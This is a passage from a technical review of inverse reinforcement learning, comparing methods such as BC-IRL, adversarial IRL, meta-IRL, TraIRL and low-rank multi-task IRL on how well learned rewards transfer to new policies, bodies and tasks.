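In the simplest test, a point moves across a plane to a goal at the centre. The learner was trained on four five-step demonstrations, one from each corner. The BC-IRL reward rose smoothly towards the goal from all sides, while the adversarial reward formed an X along the four demonstrated routes. Szot and colleagues then froze each reward and used it to train new policies, both from the original starting positions and from new ones that did not overlap with them. The table gives the final squared distance from the goal, so lower is better.

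| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL (matches the expert's state frequencies) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning (estimates Z from samples) | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Maximum entropy with Z computed exactly | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |

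Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the standard errors for adversarial IRL and exact maximum entropy on new starts (0.78 and 0.62) are larger than the averages. The ranking of those two is therefore uncertain, although BC-IRL was consistently close to the goal.

The adversarial reward was also less wrong than the table suggests. With three times as much training, a new policy reached 0.08. The reward peaked close to the goal, as expected, since four demonstrated routes cross there, but the flat floor gave the policy little help in finding the peak. Much of the failure in this test was therefore due to slow learning, which matters more for a physical robot than for a simulated one.

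A harder version added an obstacle and gave 100 demonstrations, all starting from the top right corner. The policy trained alongside the BC-IRL reward finished 0.08 from the goal, but new policies trained on that reward finished 0.62 away from the original starts and 0.79 away from new ones. Exact maximum entropy finished 0.83 away from the new starts, no real difference given BC-IRL's standard error of 0.65. The four demonstrations from four sides gave a much better reward than these 100 from one corner, although the obstacle and longer route also made this task harder. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal trained better policies than BC-IRL's reward did.

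In the main robot test, a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints had 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. The goals in all 100 demonstrations lay in a cube with 20 cm sides. The table gives success rates for goals from larger cubes.

| Side of the cube of goals | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, adversarial reward | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 86% |
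| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 35% |

The smallest cube is a weak test, because every goal in it is within 9 cm of the original cube and the arm only has to come within 10 cm of the goal. In the largest cube, which has about 21 times the volume of the original, the adversarial reward was no better than cloning, so it had lost the advantage that IRL is supposed to have. When Szot and colleagues tested only goals outside the original region, the result was almost the same, with 78% for BC-IRL and 34% for adversarial IRL.

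The second robot, TriFinger, had to move each of its three fingertips to its own target after a single demonstration. New policies finished about 0.006 from the target with the BC-IRL reward and 0.012 with the adversarial one, however widely the starting positions varied. From the original starting positions, the distances were 0.002 and 0.007. Most of the gap between the two rewards therefore existed before the starting positions changed, so TriFinger is weaker evidence about generalisation than the Fetch arm.

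Szot and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations for the Fetch arm. When they cut it from 100 to 5, success in the largest cube fell from 76% to 69% for BC-IRL and rose from 38% to 42% for adversarial IRL. (The 38% is from the appendix; the main results give 34% for the same setting.) Both changes are within the variation between runs, so twenty times as many demonstrations from the same small cube made little difference to either method. The researchers did not vary how widely the demonstrated goals were spread, which would have tested diversity directly.

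BC-IRL also needs a reinforcement learning algorithm whose updates it can differentiate with respect to the reward, which rules out some of the most data-efficient ones. Setting the policy's learning rate too high often ruined training. No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the robot results rest on three to five runs per setting by one group.

### Is the objective to blame?

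Szot and colleagues blame the maximum-entropy objective, but Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, blame a shortcut that modern methods use to optimise it. Early IRL methods trained a policy to completion after every change to the reward, so the final reward had already trained one successfully. Adversarial methods save time by making only a small policy update after each change. Their final reward therefore only has to correct the current policy, which is already nearly expert. It may be useless for training a new policy, which visits states that the current policy stopped visiting long ago.

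Sapora and colleagues still trained the reward and policy against each other, but with a slightly different loss and three main changes. They stored trajectories from all earlier policies so that the reward network kept training on early mistakes, averaged five reward networks trained against five policies, and occasionally reset a policy to random behaviour. The learner received 100 expert trajectories for simulated walking bodies. New policies trained on the standard method's reward stopped improving well below the expert's score, even in the source environment, and scored below zero on the ant. Rewards learned with the changes trained much better policies from the same demonstrations.

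They then dealt with the flat floor separately, by adding potential shaping to make the reward easier to learn from. An evolutionary search tried 64 versions of the shaping in each of 300 generations and kept the ones that made training fastest. This took about 19,000 partial training runs, so it is only practical in a simulator. New policies trained with the shaping learned faster and performed better in the end, including on bodies with altered limb lengths.

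These results weaken the case that the objective alone is at fault, but they do not refute Szot and colleagues. Neither group tested the other's method, and exact maximum entropy also did poorly on the navigation task, even though it has no half-trained policy to overfit to. This result would be strong evidence against the shortcut explanation if its error bars were smaller.

Both repairs leave the demonstrations unchanged. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, instead varied the demonstrations and kept an adversarial objective. A simulated robot arm was given the reward for its task but had to learn a second reward, for moving at a certain speed, from experts. With 60,000 trajectories for a single target position, the policy trained alongside the learned reward moved at the right speed, but a new policy trained on that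 reward did not, even with the same target. The learned reward's correlation with the true one was only 0.18. With 10,000 trajectories for each of five targets, new policies reached 82% to 93% of the right speed on unseen targets, depending on the task. The five-target learner had fewer trajectories in total, so the variety must have helped. But it also trained five policies against one shared reward, much as Sapora and colleagues did, so the variety may not explain all of the improvement.

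McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, give cleaner evidence on coverage, although they learned rewards from comparisons between short trajectories rather than from demonstrations. They fixed the number of comparisons and varied how long the policy trained between rounds of data collection. On half-cheetah, longer training produced a better policy, but new policies trained on the final reward did worse. This is probably because a skilled policy supplies mostly good trajectories, so the reward network learns little about the poor states where a new policy begins. The effect did not appear in a small grid world, but averaging five reward networks there prevented retraining failures without new data, because a single network sometimes assigned very high rewards to states absent from its training data and averaging reduced these errors.

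The evidence suggests that either changing the objective or broadening the demonstrations can reduce overfitting. A researcher could compare the two by training BC-IRL and adversarial IRL on 100 Fetch demonstrations from the small cube, then on 100 from the large one, and testing all four rewards on goals outside both cubes. Coverage would be the main problem if the adversarial reward caught up when the demonstrations were spread out, and the objective would be the main problem if the gap stayed the same. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

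### When the reward follows the wrong feature

A better objective cannot remove confounding. In the kitchen with the cupboard under the window, the window reward and the cupboard reward give BC-IRL the same error, so minimizing that error does not favor the cupboard reward.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked for this kind of mistake in reward networks. They trained the networks on the true reward values along an expert's trajectories, which should be easier than inferring a reward from behaviour. In one grid world, an agent earned 1 for covering a goal block that appeared in one of two corners. The researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected the network's output, then tested their guesses with artificial images. The network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which was correct in the training data because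 the agent hides the block when it reaches it. But the network also output nearly 1 for an image with no goal, and nearly 0 for an image where the agent had reached one of two goals.

Policies trained on this reward still did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, even in a version with two goals. Covering one goal block left fewer visible, so the wrong rule rewarded the right behaviour. Michaud and colleagues note that the learned reward would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that made all the goals disappear.

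In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, which changes the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the score changes one step later, and the network relied on the ball instead. When the researchers removed the score from Seaquest, the learned reward became noisy, and policies trained on it scored 540 instead of 712. But the scores of policies trained on the true reward dropped even more, from 1,746 to 934, so the loss of the spurious cue may not explain the decline. Inspecting a learned reward can therefore reveal that it uses the wrong feature, but not how much harm this will do.

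Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found much more harmful mistakes. They learned rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations, and a program used the true reward to choose the better of two trajectories. In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon toward the back of the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward kept increasing in that direction, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In another task, a two-jointed arm had to touch a target. Speed was slightly correlated with success in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun as fast as it could.

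Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching arm's performance but did not help the feeding robot, because the distance between spoon and mouth is relevant and the network had only learned the wrong rule for it. When the food, also a relevant input, was hidden from the reward network, the robot brought an empty spoon to the mouth and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even with the food hidden from it.

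Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%, but a robot that had to scratch an itch still succeeded only 1% of the time. The researchers also collected new comparisons from the current policy's behaviour for 50 rounds. This should have exposed the reward network's errors, but the policies remained poor. Wider coverage therefore helps with confounding only if the new data separate the confounded features. For the feeding robot, the data would need to include trajectories in which the spoon goes too far.

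Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, return to demonstrations and get the missing information from language. A person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug and says, for example, "Stay away from the laptop". A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the reward network if its output changes:

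total loss = IRL loss + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant inputs change)

This approach did up to 15% better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data. In the kitchen, it could make the robot ignore the window's position without needing a second kitchen. But it depends on the language model marking the right inputs, and it would not have corrected the feeding robot's mistake, which involved an input that does matter.

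### Signs of an overfitted reward

Researchers usually check a machine learning model by holding back some data and testing whether the model predicts it. This check can be badly misleading for learned rewards, because the held-back data come from the same narrow set of situations as the training data. The rewards learned by Tien and colleagues passed this check easily.

| Task | Held-back comparisons predicted correctly | Success of a policy trained on the learned reward | Success of a policy trained on the true reward |
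|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

When the researchers added noise to the simulated person's choices, a reward that predicted 99.5% of the validation comparisons trained worse policies than one that predicted 98.5%. Held-back demonstrations from the usual starting positions have the same weakness, because they can confirm that the reward is high in the states demonstrators usually visit but provide no information about the reward elsewhere.

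Training a new policy from scratch is a much better test. If the new policy is bad, comparing its score under the learned reward with a good policy's score can help to explain why. On the feeding task, the learned reward gave the bad policy trained on it 277 points and the good policy 124, so reinforcement learning had found high-scoring behaviour but the reward was wrong. On half-cheetah with the largest dataset, the trained policy scored 191 and the good one 816, so the reward correctly favoured the good behaviour but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. This comparison doesn't require the true reward, because a recorded demonstration can serve as the good behaviour and a person can judge whether the new policy is bad.

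How long the new policy trains also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on rewards it had corrected using feedback. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But when the glucose policy trained for much longer than the policies used during reward learning, its performance got worse. A reward that works in a short training run can therefore fail in a longer one, because the policy has more time to find states where the reward is too high.

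If the true reward is available, as in a simulation, comparing EPIC distances on two sets of states can also reveal that a learned reward may fit only the states it was trained on. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward on the training data than one learned from perfect choices, with distances of 0.136 and 0.165. On the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, the reward learned from noisy choices was farther from the true reward, at 0.164 against 0.130.

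A new policy can fail even when the reward is right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent that earns the true reward for collecting the coin may learn only to run right. Anyone who retrains a policy to test a learned reward should therefore also vary the layout during retraining, or they may mistake a flaw in the policy for a flaw in the reward.

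## Experiments that learn what several tasks have in common

When the goal changes, for example from cups to plates, at most part of a learned reward can carry over. Several research groups have tried to learn the shared parts from demonstrations of more than one task. They use the word "task" loosely, since in some experiments the goal changes and in others only the body or its dynamics change. The methods also differ in how much of the shared structure they learn from the data and how much a designer has to supply.

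### A shared starting point

Meta-IRL uses demonstrations of many tasks to make it easier to infer the reward for a new one. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shared the starting values θ of a reward network. For each training task, their method splits the demonstrations into two groups and adjusts the network with a gradient step on the first group:

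φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L measures how badly the reward explains the first group, and α is the size of the step. The method then measures how badly the adjusted reward φ explains the second group, and changes θ to reduce this error across all the tasks. A good starting point only has to be a few steps away from the reward for each task. It doesn't have to fit every task itself, which would make a robot reach for cups and plates at once. For a home robot, the starting point might include preferences that all tasks share, such as avoiding obstacles and keeping a reasonable distance from people. In two sets of tasks that the learner saw as raw images, the method needed substantially fewer demonstrations of a new task than existing methods.

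Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, used the same reward network for every task and gave it an extra input, a code m that represents the task. A second network infers m from a single demonstration, so a new task needs only a new code. Because the training demonstrations have no task labels, the reward network could ignore m and reward the demonstrators' average behaviour. To prevent this, the training objective favours rewards that lead to behaviour from which the second network can recover m. The method inferred rewards for new tasks with simulated bodies and robot arms, using one demonstration per task. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learned a new task from one demonstration in a grid world, where single-task methods needed hundreds.

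These methods work for new tasks that resemble the training tasks, and they usually need to run policies in all the training environments. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) later tested the method of Yu and colleagues on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, and it succeeded only 11% of the time on average. They attribute this to the amount of practice that meta-training requires, since every method was given the same fixed amount. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because only the other methods started from a policy cloned from demonstrations.

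### One code for several bodies

Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, look for common structure in the states instead. Their main example is the simulated four-legged ant running with two of its legs disabled. Ants with different disabled legs move their remaining legs differently, but their torsos travel forward similarly. A reward based on the torso's motion should therefore suit any of these ants, whereas one based on leg positions would suit only the ants in the demonstrations.

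Their method, TraIRL, learns from recorded states of experts in at least two source tasks. It trains four parts together.

1. An encoder, shared by all the source tasks, compresses each state into a short code. For the ant, it turns 27 measurements into 16 numbers.
2. A separate decoder for each source task rebuilds the full state from the code. Details peculiar to one body can therefore go into its decoder and need not take up room in the code.
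3. A discriminator learns to tell the experts' codes from those of policies in training. Its training also changes the encoder, so the code keeps information that separates good running from bad.
4. A small reward network learns to give high values to codes that the discriminator scores as typical of an expert.

A new policy then learns from scratch in the target environment, using the frozen encoder and reward but no demonstrations from that environment. Many rewards learned by adversarial methods fail this retraining test.

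Gui and Doshi collected 50 expert trajectories from each source environment. The ant had legs 1 and 2 disabled in one source and legs 0 and 3 disabled in the other, and the target ants had other pairs disabled. The half-cheetah has two legs. Its rear leg was disabled in one source and its front leg in the other, while both legs worked in the target. The table gives the true reward earned in the target environments.

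| Method | Half-cheetah, both legs working | Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL with several environments | 3,726 | 2,098 | 2,190 |
| RIME | 4,061 | 2,191 | 2,188 |
| I2L (imitates states under changed dynamics) | 4,513 | 2,585 | 2,618 |
| TraIRL | 5,835 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| Expert | 6,420 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

TraIRL reached 87% to 91% of the expert's score, compared with 70% to 77% for the best baseline. Much of this performance seems to be due to the shared code. When the researchers removed the part of the training that rebuilds states from codes, half-cheetah still scored about 4,100 in both source tasks but only 1,084 in the target.

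To find out what the code contained, they shifted each measurement up and down and looked at how much the code changed. The ant's code was most sensitive to the torso's forward speed. The standard reward for these bodies is mostly for forward speed, so the method had found the right feature without a designer specifying it. This was easier than the word "abstraction" may suggest, because forward speed was already one of the 27 measurements and the method only had to select it, rather than construct it from something like camera images.

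The half-cheetah result depends heavily on tuning. TraIRL scored 5,835 in the target when the weight on a penalty that keeps the discriminator's output smooth was set to 10. With a weight of 1, it scored only 3,228, even though it did better in both source tasks. Someone without the target's true reward would have no reason to prefer 10. None of the other six settings that Gui and Doshi report scored above 4,548, which is about level with the best baseline, and they ran the baselines at default settings. Their text also gives the target score at the chosen setting as 4,746 in one place, rather than the 5,835 in the tables. The lower figure would nearly eliminate the lead over the best baseline. The ant results don't have this discrepancy and are probably safer evidence.

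Gui and Doshi also prove a theorem about when rewards transfer, but it guarantees little. They measure the distance between two sets of codes as the smallest average distance the codes in one set must move to match the other. The theorem assumes that the source expert's codes are close both to the target expert's codes and to those of a policy trained on the learned reward in the source. By the triangle inequality, the target expert's codes are then close to that policy's codes, which is how the paper defines a transferable reward. This definition doesn't involve any policy trained in the target, or how much true reward such a policy would lose. An encoder that gave every state the same code would satisfy it perfectly, but any reward computed from that code would be the same for good and bad states.

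The method failed in a test where leg 0 was disabled in both source ants but was the only working leg in the target. The new policy scored 152, compared with 1,655 for the expert and between 131 and 169 for the three baselines. After the researchers adapted the encoder using one expert trajectory from the target, the score rose to 1,397.

When the goal changes, a learned reward may not be enough on its own. In a simulation of care work, a robot arm learned from feeding two patients, one still and one with tremors, and then had to scratch an itch. A policy trained only on TraIRL's learned reward scored −20.1, about the same as the best baseline. Gui and Doshi then added a bonus for reaching the itch, which raised TraIRL's score to −3.8 and the baseline's to −10.1; the expert scored −1.2. Something useful about moving the arm evidently carried over from feeding, but a designer had to specify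 where the arm should go.

The designer also helped in the most ambitious test, which moved a reward from the ant to half-cheetah. With one half-cheetah demonstration to train a new encoder, the resulting policy scored 5,379, about 84% of the expert's score. Without any demonstration it scored 4,822, but in that version the researchers supplied the goal by altering the learner's own recorded states to show an expert's forward speed.

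### New pairings of body and goal

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) handles changing goals by learning two codes, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. It then combines a body and a goal that each appeared in the source demonstrations, but never together. The half-cheetah experiment used twelve pairings.

| Working legs | Run forward | Run backward | Walk forward | Walk backward |
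|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front only | source | source | target | source |
| Back only | source | target | source | source |
| Both | target | source | source | source |

To run forward on both legs, the learner can get information about having two working legs from the other three pairings in the bottom row, and about running forward from the two one-legged runners.

During training, the method pulls together the dynamics codes of expert states that share a body and a stage of movement, such as standing or walking, even if the goals differ. It pushes the codes of other pairs apart. It treats the goal codes in the same way, with the roles of body and goal exchanged. The reward for a state s is then

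R(s) = z_d(s) · z̄_d + z_g(s) · z̄_g

where z_d(s) and z_g(s) are the state's two codes, and z̄_d and z̄_g are the average expert codes for the target's body and goal at the same stage. A state earns a high reward if it resembles what experts with that body do and also what experts with that goal do.

The designer supplies most of this structure by labeling every state with the body, the goal and the stage of movement. The learner also receives 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in the target, or 200 states if the trajectory has 1,000 steps. The algorithm trains a policy in the target alongside the reward, so the results don't show how well the finished reward would train a new policy.

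Across four simulated bodies, ConTraIRL scored between 0.93 and 0.97 in the new pairings and TraIRL scored between 0.50 and 0.57, where 1 is the expert's score. When the dynamics varied but the goal did not, both methods scored between 0.96 and 0.98, so TraIRL's weakness was handling several goals.

It is less clear that separate codes are the remedy. A version of ConTraIRL with a single encoder scored only 0.27 to 0.59 on three of the bodies, and Gui and colleagues take this drop as evidence for separating the factors. But PCIL, an imitation method that learns one code for body and goal together, scored between 0.88 and 0.92 in the new pairings, so the single-encoder version must have had some other weakness too. The separation in the full ConTraIRL was also incomplete, since a classifier could guess the goal from the dynamics code 44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

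The few expert states from the target turned out to be essential. The table gives half-cheetah scores as the researchers provided fewer of them.

| Share of one target trajectory provided | ConTraIRL | PCIL | TraIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Combining the two codes was almost useless without target states. The method's theory assumes that the codes separate body and goal exactly, and that some policy in the target can match both expert averages at once. The bottom row suggests that these assumptions were far from true. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that labelled source demonstrations make a small sample of target behaviour more useful.

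The advantage was larger in a harder simulation, where a robot arm had to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch an itch while avoiding a pillar in one of ten positions. In new pairings of pillar and goal, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, twice as often as the best baseline. To reduce the labelling, Gui and colleagues grouped trajectories by joint position and speed, and recovered the body labels with 95.6% accuracy. They still had to know how many bodies there were and have access to each one.

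### Related tasks when the new one has few demonstrations

Liu and Zhang's method needs less labelling, since the demonstrations only have to be sorted by task. It uses 200 demonstrations of each related task and between 2 and 25 of the new one, and the agent can practise only the new task. A robot might be in this position if it had recordings of cleaning jobs in many homes but could move around in only one of them.

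The reward has two parts:

R(s,a,s′) = d(s,a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The first part comes from a network that takes a whole demonstration and a single state and action, and estimates whether an expert at the demonstrated task produced that state and action. It trains on matching examples from the same task, mismatched examples from different tasks, and the learner's own attempts, which also count as mismatches. The tasks therefore share a rule for comparing behaviour with a demonstration. In the kitchen, the network might learn from cups and cutlery that an object should end up where the demonstrator put it, and then apply this to plates.

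The second part helps a learner that has strayed from the demonstrated states. The function p estimates how many steps away the nearest expert state is. It is zero at expert states, and training pushes it as high as possible elsewhere, subject to

p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ

for every step from s to s′ that the learner has taken. The estimate can therefore never exceed the length of the shortest known way back, with each step counting as ζ. Liu and Zhang set ζ to 0.001 and λ to 100, so a step towards the expert states earns 0.1. Apart from discounting, this is potential shaping with φ = −λp, and it serves the same purpose as the shaping that Sapora and colleagues added to their rewards.

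On nine simulated tasks, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best of nine baselines chosen separately for each task. The lead varied a lot between tasks. In door opening, the method succeeded 97% of the time and the best baseline 50%. In door locking, the method succeeded 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 32 points, and the best baseline 52%. In the maze, another method that rewards progress towards the goal did slightly better, with 96% against 94%.

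The related tasks matter most when demonstrations of the new task are scarce. Without the related tasks, the method did about as well in most environments as with the second part of the reward alone. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, it succeeded 85% of the time across five tasks, compared with 70% for three simpler methods. Liu and Zhang no longer see a clear advantage with that many demonstrations.

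They also acknowledge that the reward cannot train a new policy from scratch, because it develops alongside the original policy. The experiment is good evidence that related tasks help a system learn a new one from a few demonstrations, but it doesn't produce a reward that someone could reuse in another kitchen.

### Filling one person's gaps with another's choices

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) treats each person's reward as a separate task. Its example is a rail network whose commuters weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. A planner who wants to close a line has to predict how each commuter would re-route, including through stations the commuter has never used.

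The method assumes that everyone's choices are mixtures of a few shared patterns. Suppose there is just one pattern, in which the log-odds of taking the train instead of the bus are 2 at station X, 1 at Y and −1 at Z. Each commuter's log-odds are this pattern multiplied by a personal number. If Ben's log-odds at X are 4, his number is 2, so his log-odds at Z should be −2 even if he has never been there. The method learns the pattern at Z from other commuters' choices and Ben's number from his choices at X.

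The method arranges the log-odds in a table with a row for each of N people and a column for each state-action pair. It assumes that the table has a low rank k, so each row is a weighted sum of the same k patterns. After estimating the patterns and each person's weights, it converts the choice probabilities into rewards and plans with those rewards under the new dynamics.

The guarantee depends on whether the data could expose every possible mistake. Let Δ be an error in the table of a kind that the estimation method could make, and d(i,s) the share of the data that shows person i in state s. The coverage constant is

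c₀ = min over Δ of [ Σ d(i,s)‖Δ(i,s)‖² / ‖Δ‖² ]

The numerator counts only the part of the error that affects observed situations. If some error changes nothing that anyone observed, c₀ is zero and the guarantee fails. But c₀ can be positive even if some people never visit some states. With two patterns, for example, the people who pass through each station must differ enough to reveal both of them there. Tran and colleagues prove that, up to constants and a smaller term, the total error in the estimated table is at most

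(1/c₀) √( kν log(2(N + SA)/δ) / n )

where n is the number of recorded choices, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ν is roughly the largest share of the data from any one person or state, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The regret in the new environment is at most proportional to this error. The multiplier grows with the planning horizon and with how much the new environment sends people to states where the reward estimate is sensitive to errors. Four times as many choices halve the bound.

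Pooling people in this way fills gaps in coverage, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, so varied tasks in one environment can't replace varied environments. With only one environment, each person's reward still has an unknown number for every state, and a hundred commuters on the same network have a hundred sets of unknown numbers. Tran and colleagues remove these unknowns by assuming that a known weighted average of the rewards in each state has a known value, but an assumption of this kind proved wrong in the landowner study by Kalouptsidi and colleagues.

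The researchers tested the method in a grid of four rooms, a driving simulator and a simulated recommendation service whose users tire of repeated topics. With 128 simulated people and 500 choices from each, they measured how well each person's learned rewards correlated with the true ones in states that only other people had visited.

| Simulation | Low-rank pooling | Separate reward for each person | Four groups with one reward each |
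|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommendations | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Pooling also saved computing time, because the expensive calculation runs once for each pattern and not once for each person. At this scale the method was about 4 to 13 times faster than fitting each person separately. (The experiments used an approximation that the guarantee doesn't cover, but a direct comparison found that it made little or no difference to the rewards.)

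They tested transfer only in the recommendation service, where they increasingly withheld each user's favourite genre. The low-rank method earned the highest returns across these changes. For two methods that fit each user separately, returns fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time the new behaviour spent in states unfamiliar to the user. The low-rank method showed no clear decline (estimated change +2.6 points, 95% interval −3.2 to 8.3).

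These simulations suit the method well because every simulated person's reward is built from four hidden preferences, so a few shared patterns were likely to describe the choices closely. The algorithm learns the patterns, but the designer assumes that a few are enough. Tran and colleagues note that this assumption can be tested on recorded choices, but they have not yet tried the method on real people's behaviour.

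### More tasks or more data?

Adding a source task usually adds demonstrations too, which makes it hard to tell whether variety helped. Gui and Doshi trained half-cheetah rewards on each source alone and on both together, then tested them on a body with two working legs. The reward learned from a body with a disabled rear leg scored 3,159, and the one from a body with a disabled front leg scored 3,352. The reward learned from both scored 5,835, though the doubts about tuning apply to this result, and it apparently had twice as many demonstrations. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain such a large gain, since extra demonstrations from one narrow region made little difference in Szot and colleagues' robot arm experiment. Testing a reward learned from 100 trajectories of a single disabled body would separate the effect of variety from that of extra data.

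Gui and Doshi also trained on ten source ants, covering every way of disabling two or three legs. New policies for ants with at most one disabled leg reached 87% to 94% of the expert's score, compared with 87% and 88% in the experiment with two sources. They conclude that more sources make the reward more transferable. But the two experiments used different target ants, and the ants with more working legs may have been easier targets.

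In Liu and Zhang's block-stacking task, success improved when the number of related tasks rose from 2 to 4 but not when it rose from 4 to 8. In lever pulling, raising the number from 5 to 18 made almost no difference. Each related task came with 200 demonstrations, so the early improvement could be due to either more variety or more data. The plateau is easier to interpret because adding more of both no longer helped.

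The earlier experiment by Glazer and colleagues is a fairer comparison, because the learner that saw several targets had fewer trajectories in total.

Tran and colleagues varied the number of choices per person from 100 to 10,000 to test whether more data about one person could replace data about others. In the driving simulator, methods that fit each person separately nearly caught up with those that also used other people's data once they had 10,000 choices per person. In the other two simulations, the separately fitted methods remained behind because more data from the same person kept covering the same states.

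They then tested whether it matters whose choices the data contains, apart from how many there are. At some states, they deleted choices by the people who revealed most about one pattern. At matched states, they deleted the same number of choices without singling out those people. As they deleted more, the error in the targeted pattern grew steadily, and by more than at the matched states. The other patterns showed little extra error. Since both sets of states lost equally many choices, the additional error came from losing a kind of person rather than from having less data. The test measured errors in the estimates and did not retrain policies in a new environment, so it doesn't show how much worse policies would perform without that variety.

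## Demonstrators who differ: when diversity misleads

Tran and colleagues gave every commuter a separate reward. Most IRL methods fit one reward to everyone, so adding demonstrators who want different things can make that reward worse. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which airline pilots flew the same prescribed flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from a single recording and ignore the rest.

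Two drivers, Ann and Ben, both want to get home safely on a three-lane road. Slow lorries fill the middle lane, so Ann always drives in the left lane and Ben in the right. With the lanes numbered −1, 0 and 1, a reward function with a single preferred position c might be −(x − c)² for driving in lane x. If Ann and Ben supply the same number of trips, the best fit under the maximum-entropy model is c = 0. The model then gives the middle lane a probability of 58%, although neither driver ever used it, and a policy that maximises this reward always drives behind the lorries. Ann's trips alone would have produced a reward that favours the left lane, which avoids the lorries.

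A reward with a separate value for each lane avoids this averaging but has another fault. If Ann supplies 40 trips and Ben 10, the best-fitting reward values the left lane above the right by log(40/10), or 1.39. That gap comes from the number of trips each driver recorded, not from either driver's preferences. An agent using this reward would stay in the left lane and miss an exit on the right worth 1 point.

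### How a habit comes to look like skill

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) gives a causal account of this problem. In adversarial IRL, the discriminator learns which steps are labelled "expert". The label should depend on how well the demonstrator acts. But each demonstrator's preferences also affect which states appear in the recordings, so pooling the recordings creates a correlation between those states and the label.

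In the example with 40 and 10 trips, suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of recorded trips and learner trips, and the learner uses the left and right lanes equally often. Experts then drove 62% of the left-lane trips but only 29% of the right-lane trips, so driving on the right counts as evidence against skill, although Ben drives as well as Ann. The visited state can be a collider, meaning a common effect of two causes (here, who is driving and how well). Holding a common effect fixed makes its causes informative about each other even if they are otherwise unrelated.

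When the learner compares its trips with one demonstrator's at a time, the link between lane and label depends on the demonstrator. With Ann's recordings, an expert drove 67% of the left-lane trips and none of the right-lane ones, and with Ben's the figures are reversed. But braking in time for a queue distinguishes both of them from a bad driver. The causal invariance principle is based on this contrast. If a feature causes success, its relation to success should be the same in every source of data.

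Ovinnikov and colleagues turn the principle into a penalty. For each demonstrator e, let L_e measure how badly the reward features φ explain that person's demonstrations. The learner minimises

Σ_e [ L_e(φ) + λ‖∇_w L_e(w·φ)‖² ], with w fixed at 1

The multiplier w is only there for testing. If making it slightly larger or smaller would improve the fit for Ann, the reward isn't yet the best one for her, and the second term is above zero. Minimising the whole sum therefore favours one reward that suits every demonstrator separately. For maximum-entropy IRL, the penalty for each person reduces to

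‖ (average features in that person's demonstrations) − (average features under the learned reward) ‖²

With equal numbers of trips, the average lane position is −1 for Ann, 1 for Ben and 0 under the pooled reward. The pooled data fit perfectly because the gaps between each driver's average and the pooled reward's average cancel. The penalty squares each gap before adding them, which gives 2. The network can reduce this penalty by relying less on lane position and more on features such as braking.

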